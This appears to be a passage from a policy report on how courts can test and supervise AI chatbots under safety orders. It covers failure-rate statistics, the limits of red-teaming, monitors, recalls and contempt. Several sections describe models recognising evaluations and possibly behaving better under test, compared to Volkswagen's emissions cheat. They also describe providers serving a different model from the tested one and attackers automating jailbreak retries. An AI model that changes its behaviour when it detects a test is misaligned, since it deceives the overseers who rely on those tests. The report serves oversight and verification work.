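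Even with Yoti's smaller average error of 1.79 years, a company faces an awkward choice about where to set the threshold. The figures below assume that errors follow a bell curve with the same spread at every age.

| Lowest estimated age the system accepts | 16-year-olds it lets in | 20-year-olds it refuses | 25-year-olds it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 19% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 21 | 1.3% | 67% | 3.7% |

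The higher threshold excludes nearly all 16-year-olds but also most 20-year-olds. That may be acceptable if the 20-year-olds can show identity documents instead, though some people have none and others won't want to give them to a chatbot company. An order should therefore limit how many adults are refused as well as how many minors are admitted. Otherwise, the company can comply by refusing most young adults.

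Testing only the accuracy of the age estimate is not enough, because a 14-year-old can have an older brother do the face scan or can use his account. The best test is to recruit teenagers, with their parents' consent, and ask them to try to get past the age check. If 15 out of 300 succeed, the true rate for teenagers who try equally hard is probably below 8%. Florida wants OpenAI to keep every minor in the state off ChatGPT, and no existing age check could achieve that.

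### How many tests a low failure rate needs

To measure a chatbot's behaviour, a tester holds many conversations with it and counts the failures. If there are none in n tests, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3 ÷ n

At that rate, a chatbot would get through all n tests without a failure only 5% of the time. The sample order for Pal required 2,000 conversations, which would support a failure rate below about 1 in 670 if none of them failed. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a tester needs 29,956 conversations without a failure to support a rate below 1 in 10,000. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed had 2,100 questions.

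If the tester finds k failures in n tests, the upper bound is the failure rate F that solves

0.05 = the sum, for i from 0 to k, of C(n, i) × F^i × (1 − F)^(n − i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. Each failure raises the number of tests needed.

| Failures found | Tests needed to support a rate below 1 in 1,000 | Tests needed to support a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
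| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10,500 | 105,100 |

Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 allows 100,000 failures over a billion relevant uses, which is far too many if each one encourages suicide.

A strict test can also reject a good product. Suppose the repaired chatbot fails once in 100,000 conversations, a tenth of the rate the judge allows. It has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 test conversations. If the tester instead runs 47,400 conversations and allows one failure, the chance of wrongly rejecting the chatbot drops to 8%. The longer test is fairer to the company and protects the public equally well.

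The pass mark therefore has to be lower than the failure rate the judge will tolerate. If the judge will accept failures in 1% of Pal's conversations, Pal should pass the 2,000-conversation test only with 12 failures or fewer (0.6%). Even if Pal's true failure rate were 0.5%, it would fail that test about one time in five, so its developer would need to aim well below the limit.

Retakes also weaken a test. A product exactly at the limit passes 5% of the time, but if the company can take the test ten times, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once. The order should require a real change to the product before each retake, and the tester should report every attempt.

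The chance that a repair worked depends on how likely it was to work before testing as well as on the test results, so a 95% confidence level does not mean a 95% chance that it worked. Suppose a judge initially thinks the repair is as likely to have worked as not, and wants the chance that it failed to be below 5%. If the failure rate is 1 in 10,000 after a failed repair and half that after a successful one, Kaur's method requires about 58,900 tests without a failure. If a successful repair eliminates almost all failures, about 29,400 are enough. Before testing begins, the judge should therefore ask the company what failure rate it expects if the repair worked.

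Carmakers faced this problem earlier. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

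Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by September 2026, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). That is almost the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example, but Waymo reached it only by carrying the public for years, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Many of those miles also tested older versions of the software. Measuring common accidents takes far fewer miles. An independent study needed only about 50 million to find that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)).

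Chatbot tests are far cheaper than road tests because a computer can hold 30,000 conversations in a day. Most of the expense is in reading them. If two clinicians each spent ten minutes on every conversation, they would need 10,000 working hours between them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a method that might reduce this work. It gives each test question a continuous risk score instead of a pass or fail, then uses the pattern of scores to predict failures across far more questions than were tested. A judge could use such a forecast to identify a problem that a small test missed, but it is weaker evidence of safety than a direct count of failures because it depends on the pattern continuing beyond the tested questions.

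### Why real failure rates can be higher

The formulas assume that the tests are independent of each other and resemble real use. Both assumptions are usually false, and the resulting errors generally favour the company.

Testers often write a few scripts and make many variations of each. If a chatbot handles one variation well, it will probably handle the others well too, so each adds less information than a completely new script. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by

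1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of variations per script and r is the correlation between their results. With 25 variations and a correlation of 0.1, 30,000 tests are worth only about 8,800. This correction is approximate, but ignoring the problem is worse.

The tester also has to define what counts as one test. Kaur describes an example from the documentation for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. The company asked 328 harmful questions, sampled five answers to each, and reported that four questions (1.2%) had produced an answer more harmful than a standard refusal. Users receive individual answers, but nobody can calculate from these figures what share of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

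Test questions may also have little in common with what people ask. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test questions with 9,089 real messages to chatbots, and found that the test questions were about three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. The failure rate on one kind of question can't be used to set a limit on the rate for another. The test sets could still resemble real attacks, which are a small part of ordinary traffic. For a self-harm order, the tester should build scripts from real conversations after the company removes names and other personal details.

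Some users search for weaknesses, so the average failure rate does not apply to them. If an attack works once in 10,000 tries on average, a person who automates 10,000 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. They can then post the successful prompt online, and it may work far more often for everyone else.

Long conversations give a chatbot more chances to fail. A chatbot that fails on one message in 10,000, however long the conversation, will fail in about 2% of 200-message conversations. The failure rate may also rise as a conversation goes on. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long exchanges. The Pal order's requirement that a quarter of the conversations run to at least 50 messages is therefore important, and the tester should report the results from those conversations separately.

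The people or programs that grade the answers make mistakes too. If graders miss one failure in five, a test that seems to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 shows only that the rate is below 1 in 8,000. The tester can measure how often graders miss failures by mixing known failures into the transcripts and counting how many they catch. Clinicians should also check everything an automated grader flags, because a grader that wrongly flags one good conversation in 1,000 will produce about 30 false failures in 30,000 tests.

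The definition of failure can change which product looks safer. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) ran each of 90 prompts 100 times on each model and counted failures under three definitions. The narrowest counted only harmful answers, the second added other failures to refuse, and the third also added gibberish. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.1% of the time. Google's Gemma produced almost none, but 14.1% of its answers were other failures to refuse. A company should not be able to choose the definition after seeing the results.

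AI agents are harder still to test because they can make many attempts at a task with several steps. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider an agent that is tested ten times on each step of a dangerous four-step task and fails every time. They ask how many attempts the agent could make in real use with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task stays below 1%. The answer is at least 169 if every mistake sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

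An agent that saves notes or files between sessions keeps some of its progress, so a judge considering a test of one of OpenAI's agents would need to know what that agent can save. The result also depends on the agent never doing better in real use than in the test, which the test cannot check.

### What adversarial testing can prove

In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, skilled people and programs try to make a product fail. One failure they can reproduce is enough to prove that the problem exists. Offlimits disproved X's claims about Grok this way, with one video. If the testers find nothing, the product may be safe, or they may have lacked the time or the right idea.

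Recent results give judges good reason to be cautious. In a test that Anthropic reported in early 2025, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a new set of safeguards without finding a single method that defeated all of them. When the company put an updated version online for about a week, a member of the public found such a method. Later that year, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the defences' designers had reported almost no successful attacks. Success against existing attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will withstand a new attack designed for it.

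An unsuccessful attack can be good evidence that a product is safe if the attackers succeed much more often against unsafe products than safe ones. Kaur gives the example of a team that breaks 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. A failed attack by that team is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers in an ordinary test designed to tell a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate. These percentages are illustrative, and few testers measure their own. Kaur also warns that when an expert tries 100 prompts, each based on the last answer, they count as one test rather than 100.

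The tester can measure the attackers' skill by giving them both the withdrawn version, which the court already knows to be unsafe, and the repaired one, without saying which is which. If they cannot break the withdrawn version, their failure to break the repaired one is very weak evidence that it is safe.

A judge can reasonably require a company to block a known attack and its close variations, as Anthropic's classifier was supposed to do. No test can confirm that every attack fails, so a judge should not make that a condition.

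### When a model recognises the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years while exceeding emissions limits on the road. The company and its Audi and Porsche brands sold about 590,000 such cars in the United States from the 2009 to 2016 model years, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The cars' software turned on the full emissions controls during a test and weakened them in normal driving, when some models produced up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

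Volkswagen's software recognised an emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. A car on a test bench can reach motorway speed without anybody turning the wheel. Every new car needed a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), as California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* explains. Repeating the official test, however, would only have produced more good results.

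Regulators found the software after researchers at West Virginia University and the International Council on Clean Transportation examined emissions in real use in 2014 (DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*). A week after accusing Volkswagen in September 2015, the EPA announced that it would screen for such software in its checks.

Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that made its cars behave differently during emissions tests. An AI model can learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, so a sworn statement that nobody programmed the model to cheat is less reassuring than it would be for a car.

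Models are already fairly good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a project with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether 12 models could tell test transcripts from real conversations. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors, and all three companies have released newer models since.

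That ability makes test results harder to trust, although it does not prove that a model acts on what it recognises. Li and colleagues cite more direct evidence from experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to test recognition and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. Tests can overstate a model's safety, but they can also understate it, because a model might behave worse in a simulation if it treats the consequences as unreal.

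A tester could look in the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognizes the test. Li and colleagues report that the share of tests in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during its training. Models that do not write out their reasoning rarely mention tests, so the absence of such remarks is weak evidence that a model has not recognized one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined internally distinguished tests from real use. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one leading model because the model mentioned being tested too often.

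If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, running 30,000 tests instead of 3,000 adds almost nothing, because they all share the same flaw. A court-appointed tester should therefore use ordinary accounts and write conversations with the spelling mistakes and changes of subject that real people produce. Afterwards, the tester can show another copy of the model a mixture of test transcripts and real ones. If the model can easily tell them apart, the judge should give the test much less weight and rely more on records of real use.

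### Whether users get the tested model

Even a perfect test report does not show that the conditions are met if the company serves the public a different model from the one tested. The company might do this to cheat, or for ordinary reasons such as compressing the model to save money or adjusting a filter after complaints. Small changes can matter; compression, for example, can restore material that a model had unlearned.

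The simplest safeguard is a dated record of every change to the weights, system instructions and filters. This record is useful and easy to keep, but it relies on the company to report its own changes accurately. A cryptographic hash can prove that a file of weights on the company's servers is the one the tester examined, but not that the company is using that file to answer the public's questions.

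Secure hardware can help check which model a company is using. Some chips can run a model in a protected area and produce a signed statement of exactly what software is running there. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this with a small model in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* When it served 64 requests at once, the protection reduced total output by less than 3%, although users waited 16% longer for the first word. These slowdowns seem acceptable, but the provider has to adopt the system and everyone has to trust the chipmaker. The signed statement should cover the filters and system instructions as well as the weights. It should also accompany every answer, because otherwise the company could run the approved model on one protected server and send most users to other servers.

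An outsider without such hardware can compare the answers statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a reference model and from the service being tested, then checked whether the two sets differed more than chance would explain. Their test typically detected a change such as compression, watermarking or further training 77.4% of the time. In the summer of 2024 they applied it to 31 services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those produced by the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. A difference would justify asking the company for an explanation, though it does not prove that the service is worse or dishonest.

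The test works less well when a company mixes models. Cai and colleagues found that when only 20% of the answers came from a compressed model, the same kind of test did no better than chance. A company could also recognise the auditor's prompts and send only those to the approved model. Asking a chatbot which model it is doesn't help, because the provider can instruct it to give any name.

Newer methods can detect smaller amounts of mixing. *API-TAIL* (2026) scores how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model. It then adjusts for innocent differences in a provider's settings, which shift all the scores together, and counts the answers that are still unusually surprising. With 200 requests, it usually detected a service that secretly answered 10% of them with another model. It wrongly flagged honest services no more than 7% of the time, and the requests cost less than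 16 cents. But it completely missed the substitution when the other model was one version of an older model from the same family.

*API-TAIL* requires a copy of the claimed model's weights, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT or Claude. A court could order the company to keep a sealed copy of the approved version and let the tester run it. Every month, the tester could send new, ordinary-looking questions to both the sealed copy and the public service. A match would be reassuring, but *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of companies that resell access to well-known models, warns that passing a comparison does not certify a service, because the test covers only the answers it sampled.

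### What the tester needs to see

A tester with only outside access sees what the public sees. This is enough to check notices and features and to find failures, and the company would find it harder to prepare a special version for the inspection. But the tester cannot tell how many real users a failure has reached, and the company may block an account that keeps asking about self-harm.

Logs of real conversations fill much of this gap because they show what people actually ask, and the model could not have behaved differently because it recognised a test. The tester can run a program over a million conversations, then have clinicians read the ones it flags and a random sample of the rest to estimate what it missed. This is probably the best evidence available for a product returning in stages, except where even one failure would be unacceptable.

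The company controls the logs, so the tester should check that they are complete. One way is to hold 300 conversations from ordinary accounts without telling the company, then look for them in the logs. If all 300 are there, the company is probably leaving out fewer than 1% of conversations like them. Because the logs are extremely private, the tester should read them on the company's own computers, with names removed, and take away only the counts.

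A tester with access to the weights can switch off the filters to see how much the product's safety depends on them, or train the model a little further to see whether dangerous knowledge returns. With access to the model's internal signals, the tester can suppress those linked to recognising that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour gets worse. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) belongs to research that tries to calculate the probability of very rare outputs from those signals, instead of waiting for the outputs to appear. An earlier method tended to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest outputs, so these calculations cannot yet replace counting failures.

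Companies will reasonably object that a leak of the weights would be disastrous, so the tester can work on the company's premises and leave without a copy. Testing the weights alone would be a mistake, because people use the model together with its filters, instructions and memory of earlier chats. A judge should normally give the tester outside access and logs for an order about everyday behaviour, and add access to the weights when a single failure could kill many people.

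### What testers can verify today

The ratings below assume that the company gives the tester the access described above.

| Condition | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The company has published a notice or policy | Verifiable | Anyone can read it |
| A form, age gate or crisis message works | Verifiable | A tester can use it and try to get past it |
| Opted-out chats stay out of training | Partly verifiable | Test accounts and training records can expose violations, but the company keeps the records |
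| The age check keeps out most minors | Partly verifiable | Volunteers can measure it, but some children will use methods they did not try |
| The company handles complaints and reports incidents | Partly verifiable | Mock complaints test the first duty; staff can hide incidents from the tester |
| Fewer than 1 in 100 ordinary conversations fail | Verifiable | A few hundred to a few thousand tests are enough, and logs can confirm the result |
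| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary conversations fail | Partly verifiable | The tests are affordable, but small errors in sampling, grading or test recognition can spoil the result |
| Fewer than 1 in 10 million conversations fail | Not verifiable before release | It would take about 30 million tests without a failure |
| The product blocks one known attack and its close variations | Partly verifiable | A tester can repeat the attack but cannot try every variation |
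| No attack works | Not verifiable | An unsuccessful search cannot rule out a method nobody has tried |
| An agent cannot leave its test environment | Partly verifiable | Attempts to escape can reveal gaps, but the agent may behave differently later |
| Users get the model that the tester approved | Partly verifiable | Hashes and comparisons help; secure hardware could settle it if it covered every answer |
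| The company has deleted a particular file | Verifiable | An inspector can match its hash and watch the deletion |
| No copy of a deleted model exists | Not verifiable | Someone may have kept a copy offline |
| The model shares human values | Not verifiable | People disagree about the standard, and tests cover only some situations |

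## Supervising, changing and ending the order

A chatbot usually changes soon after it returns to the market. Its developer may adjust a filter within days and replace the whole model within months, so a good test result from March is weak evidence about the product people use in July. The court therefore has to keep checking the product after its return, but it also has to end its supervision at some point.

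### Reports, incidents and repeat tests

The cheapest way to supervise the order is to require the company to report regularly to the court, but such reports are hard to trust without independent checks. In 2021 Boeing settled a criminal charge over the 737 MAX by promising the US Justice Department that it would improve its compliance and report its progress, with no independent monitor. In May 2024 the department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement.

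Incident reports are more useful if the reporting rule leaves the company little to interpret. US carmakers must report a crash if a driver-assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the impact (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*). Without that window, they would not have to report a crash if the system switched off one second before it. An order against a chatbot could similarly require the company to report any death or serious injury it learned of if the user had discussed self-harm with the chatbot in the previous 30 days, whether or not the company thought the chatbot was to blame.

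Even a clear rule depends on the company's records. Lambert found that Tesla had blacked out the description of the Missouri crash in the public version of its report. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an audit of Tesla's late crash reports. Tesla blamed a data-collection problem that it said it had fixed. Electrek (2026) reported that, in an investigation of traffic violations by Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software, the agency gave Tesla until 9 March 2026 to supply some of the data because the company had not finished listing the incidents. A court can avoid some of these delays by giving its monitor direct access to the logs.

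The company should also repeat the safety tests when it changes the product. A full test of 2,000 conversations would be excessive for a change as small as a new phone number for a crisis line. After small changes, the tester could hold 500 conversations and run the full test only if six or more fail. Suppose, as before, that the judge will tolerate failures in 1% of Pal's conversations. The short test raises a false alarm about 4% of the time if Pal's true failure rate is 0.5%, and catches the problem about 93% of the time if an update has pushed the rate up to 2%. Over 12 monthly tests, a chatbot that stays at 0.5% still has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so a bad result should lead to the full test rather than immediate closure.

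Each new model needs the full test, which Pal passes with 12 failures or fewer. If Pal's true failure rate were 0.5%, it would have about a 60% chance of failing at least one of four full tests in a year. At 0.25%, the chance would fall below 1%. A developer that expects to release often therefore needs a much wider safety margin.

### Who appoints and pays the monitor

An independent monitor is an outside person or firm that checks compliance and reports to the court or regulator. Under Rule 53 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can appoint a "master" to do this. The judge sets the master's fee and must consider whether the cost is fair to the parties. In a settlement with an agency, the company often proposes the monitor and the agency approves the choice. The company usually pays in both cases.

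Facebook's experience suggests that approval alone is a weak safeguard. A 2012 FTC order required Facebook to hire an outside assessor to review its privacy programme every two years. Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC, which found the company's controls effective for the two years to February 2017. Facebook had learned during that period that Cambridge Analytica held data taken from its users. The FTC's 2019 order let the agency remove the assessor and required the assessor to do its own sampling and testing rather than rely mainly on what managers said.

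A court can suspect capture when the monitor mostly repeats the company's statements, warns staff before each test, or finds nothing while journalists keep finding faults. The court can reduce the risk by choosing the monitor itself, fixing the monitor's term in advance, and barring the monitor from other work for the company for a few years afterwards.

Even an honest monitor may lack expertise. In 2013 a federal judge found that Apple had conspired to raise e-book prices and appointed the lawyer Michael Bromwich to monitor the company. He had little experience of competition law, so he hired a specialist. Apple objected to paying for both, and to a first bill of $138,432 for two weeks' work. An appeals court let the monitoring continue but stressed its limits.

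A small team with a fixed budget will usually monitor a chatbot order better than one eminent lawyer, because no single person is likely to understand model training, statistics and teenage suicide. A monitor without that knowledge will tend to check what is easy to check, such as whether the company has a safety policy. A judge could test candidates by giving them a list of recent changes to a model and asking which ones need a new test and why.

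### Penalties and contempt

In US courts, civil contempt is meant to make a company comply with an order or to compensate the claimant, while criminal contempt punishes past disobedience and brings the protections of a criminal trial. For civil contempt, the claimant generally needs clear and convincing evidence but doesn't have to prove that the company meant to disobey. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a judge should not use civil contempt when there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order barred the conduct.

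A company can comply with the literal terms of an order and still be in contempt. A 2021 injunction required Apple to let app developers direct customers to payment pages outside its App Store. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission of up to 27% on the resulting sales and showed customers discouraging warnings. In April 2025 the judge held Apple in civil contempt.

Daily fines work best when the company can stop them by complying. In *Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), a Virginia judge announced a fine for each future breach of a detailed order about conduct during a strike, then imposed more than $64 million in fines. The Supreme Court held that $52 million of this was criminal punishment, so the union should have had a jury trial. A US order that set a fine for each forbidden chatbot answer, or that copied the Dutch penalty against Grok, could fall under the same rule. It is safer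 for the court to hold a hearing after a breach and then fine the company for each day until it repairs the fault.

### Software fixes that needed a second look

Cars provide the best public record of what happens after a software repair. On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars with Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs an attentive driver. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the agency had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. Tesla's wireless update made the attention checks stricter and suspended drivers' use of Autopilot for a week if they repeatedly ignored warnings.

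NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a repair works, on 25 April 2024. By then it knew of 20 crashes involving updated cars. Its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) divides them into nine in which the car hit something in its path, six in which it lost grip, and five in which the driver had accidentally turned off the automatic steering while the cruise control stayed on.

The letter describes three weaknesses in the repair itself:

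- When testers covered the cabin camera, they could not find any difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.
- One new setting, meant to make it clearer when automatic steering had stopped, was off by default in cars already on the road. Drivers could change it back, even while driving.
- Tesla had later altered the sensitivity of one of the attention checks.

The third point matters most for AI. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 blocks some harmless programming requests, so the company has a commercial reason to relax it. Relaxing it may be a good decision, but an order should require the company to give notice and run a new test first.

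The update may have prevented some crashes, so the twenty that occurred do not show that it failed. NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage of cars with and without the update so that it could compare crash rates before and after. A court supervising a chatbot also needs to know how much the product is used. If reported incidents fall from 40 a month to 30 while conversations fall by half, the product has become more dangerous per conversation.

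Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, by the last quarter of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). As of early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the recall query, the agency appears not to have published a decision closing it.

Waymo recalled the software in 444 robotaxis in February 2024 after two of them hit the same towed pickup truck, in 672 that June after one hit a utility pole, and in 1,212 in May 2025 over collisions with gates and chains. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes another recall. These recalls concerned different faults, so they could be a sign that Waymo finds and fixes problems as it expands.

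The school-bus recall is more worrying because the same fault continued. Waymo's cars could slow down or stop for a school bus and then drive past it while its red lights were still flashing. The company reported that it finished updating the software on 17 November 2025, and it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). But most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the update.

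The agency opened a recall query on 6 November 2026, almost a year after the repair. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026. That is encouraging, but citations require someone to record the violation, and few school buses run in the summer. The incident count is also imperfect, because more people may have reported violations once the problem was in the news.

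The schools' help was valuable because they did not work for Waymo. A court could get similar help by publishing a simple form for parents, teachers and doctors to report a chatbot's answers directly to the monitor.

Older manufacturers have trouble with software repairs too. NHTSA opened three recall queries in the two weeks to 6 November, including one into Ford Maverick trucks whose rear-view camera image could still freeze after an update. So an order should schedule a second check from the start, in case the first repair does not work.

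### California's case against Tesla's marketing

California's Department of Motor Vehicles showed that an agency can get a quick change by holding a penalty in reserve. In November 2023 it accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative judge proposed that the department suspend Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days.

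On 16 December 2025 the department accepted her findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot", according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Faces California Sales Halt Over Marketing of Autopilot* (2025) reported that the remaining suspension would not take effect for 90 days. Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025) quoted the department's director as wanting to give Tesla "one more chance". On 17 February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using the name in its California marketing, so it could keep selling cars there without interruption.

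The threat worked because Tesla knew exactly what it had to change and what it would lose if it didn't. The case had taken over two years, but Tesla complied within about two months of the decision. A judge could do the same with a chatbot by signing a closure order and suspending the order as long as the chatbot passes its tests.

The California case also shows that an order covering only a product's name does little for safety. Changing the wording was the right remedy for misleading advertising, but it did not make the cars safer. In January Tesla had stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the US and Canada, which steered buyers towards FSD at $99 a month, according to Electrek (2026). FSD is itself under investigation over safety. One investigation, into how it performs in poor visibility, covers more than 3 million cars and follows nine incidents, one of them fatal, according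 to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*.

### How a court changes an order

The leading US case on changing a consent decree is *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). In 1979 officials in Boston agreed to build a new jail with one prisoner to a cell. The number of prisoners then grew much faster than expected, and the sheriff asked to put two in some cells. The Supreme Court held that a party seeking to change a decree must show a significant change in facts or law, and that the new terms must be suitably tailored to it. A change in facts may count if it makes compliance substantially more onerous, if unforeseen obstacles make the decree unworkable, or if enforcing the decree unchanged would harm the public interest.

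A party normally can't reopen an order because of something it expected when it agreed to the decree. Every AI developer expects to replace its models, so a new model is a poor reason. A better reason would be evidence that the required age check wrongly locks out far more adults than anyone predicted. A new statute could also be enough. If Congress passed a law like Anthropic's draft bill, a developer under a state court's order might ask the judge to lift any part that the law overrode.

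Claimants can also ask for changes. In *United States v. United Shoe Machinery* (1968), the government argued that a ten-year-old decree had failed to restore competition in the market for shoe-making machines. The Supreme Court held that a judge could strengthen a decree that had not achieved its purpose.

It is better to provide for likely changes in the original order, so that the parties don't have to argue about the *Rufo* standard several times a year. The order could let the monitor approve new test scripts and small changes to the schedule, but require the judge's approval for anything that affects what the chatbot may do.

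A company must normally obey an injunction during its appeal unless a court grants a stay. Under *Nken v. Holder* (2009), judges consider whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it will win the appeal, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay would substantially injure others, and where the public interest lies. In AI cases, the decision on a stay can matter more than the appeal because the company may have retired the disputed model before the appeals court rules. A partial stay is often fairest. For example, the court could let a chatbot remain available to adults while keeping the protections for children in force.

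Orders also need an end date. The FTC's consumer-protection orders usually last 20 years, and a developer that releases three models a year would release about 60 in that time. Orders can also stay in force after they stop making sense. The decrees that stopped Hollywood studios from owning cinemas dated from the late 1940s, and a federal judge did not end them until 2020. With an end date, whoever wants the order to continue has to justify extending it. For a chatbot, two or three years seems a reasonable default, with an extension if the company has failed a recent test or hidden an incident.

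### Name, weights or function

A company can escape an order that names a product by renaming the product, and it can escape an order that covers a model's weights by training a new model. An order covering the weights can also be too broad, since the same weights may power a harmless dictation tool.

An order defined by function still applies after both changes. For instance, it would cover any service through which the company offers open-ended conversation to minors. But the boundary of such an order is hard to draw. NHTSA's inquiry into Autopilot defines the system it covers by what the software does, but expressly excludes FSD. When Tesla moved its new customers from Autopilot to FSD, they fell outside that inquiry, and only the agency's separate FSD investigations could cover them.

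The order should prohibit the function itself, so that the prohibition applies automatically to the next model. Approval should cover only the exact version that the tester examined, including its weights, filters and system instructions, and should end when the company changes any of them. The order can make an exception for urgent security repairs. The company could release these at once if it told the monitor within a day and tested them afterwards.

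### When to tighten, loosen or end supervision

| What the monitor finds | Sensible response |
|---|---|
| Too many failures in a full test | Restore the last approved version, or close the feature |
| An incident that the company knew about and did not report | Give the monitor direct access to the incident log, and consider contempt |
| Faults that outsiders found and the monitor missed | Write new test scripts, and replace the monitor if it happens again |
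| A new product that does the same thing outside the order's wording | Ask the judge to extend the definition |
| Many refusals of harmless requests | Narrow the forbidden category or add examples of permitted answers |
| Several new models that pass easily at the first attempt | Test less often |
| A long period of good results and honest reports | End the order |

Concealment should count for more than a single bad test, as it did for Cruise. A company that promptly reports its own failure has shown that the reporting system works, so a judge should be careful not to punish it in a way that discourages other companies from reporting theirs.

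NHTSA's inquiry into Actually Smart Summon, a Tesla feature that drives an empty car across a car park to its owner, is a useful model for ending supervision. The agency opened the inquiry in January 2025 after low-speed collisions and closed it on 3 April 2026, according to NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026). Tesla released six software updates while the inquiry was open. Electrek reported that the agency cited the low number and severity of the incidents, but said the closure was not a finding that no defect existed and kept the right to act again. A judge could likewise end an order but let the claimant return to court if serious failures reappear.

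A judge would want more evidence than that for a product that had contributed to deaths. In *Board of Education of Oklahoma City v. Dowell* (1991), the Supreme Court asked whether the school board had complied with a desegregation order in good faith for a reasonable time and had removed the traces of past discrimination as far as practicable. The equivalent for a chatbot would be honest reporting and low failure rates across several models, since good results from one model might be luck.

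### Pal's first year back

The schedule below applies these ideas to Pal, the hypothetical chatbot that had encouraged self-harm, using invented results. If Pal fails a test, the order requires its developer, Example AI, to close minors' chats unless it restores the last approved version within 24 hours. The monitor runs the short test once a month unless a full test is due.

| Month | What happens | What the court or monitor does |
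|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pal fails in 5 of 2,000 conversations | Reopens open-ended chat for minors |
| 1–2 | The short tests find 1 and then 2 failures in 500 | Makes no change |
| 3 | A new model fails in 6 of 2,000 conversations before release | Approves the new model |
| 4 | Example AI loosens a filter without notice; the short test finds 9 failures in 500, and the full test 31 in 2,000 | Makes the company restore the old filter; runs short tests every two weeks for three months |
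| 5 | A revised filter fails in 4 of 2,000 conversations | Approves the filter |
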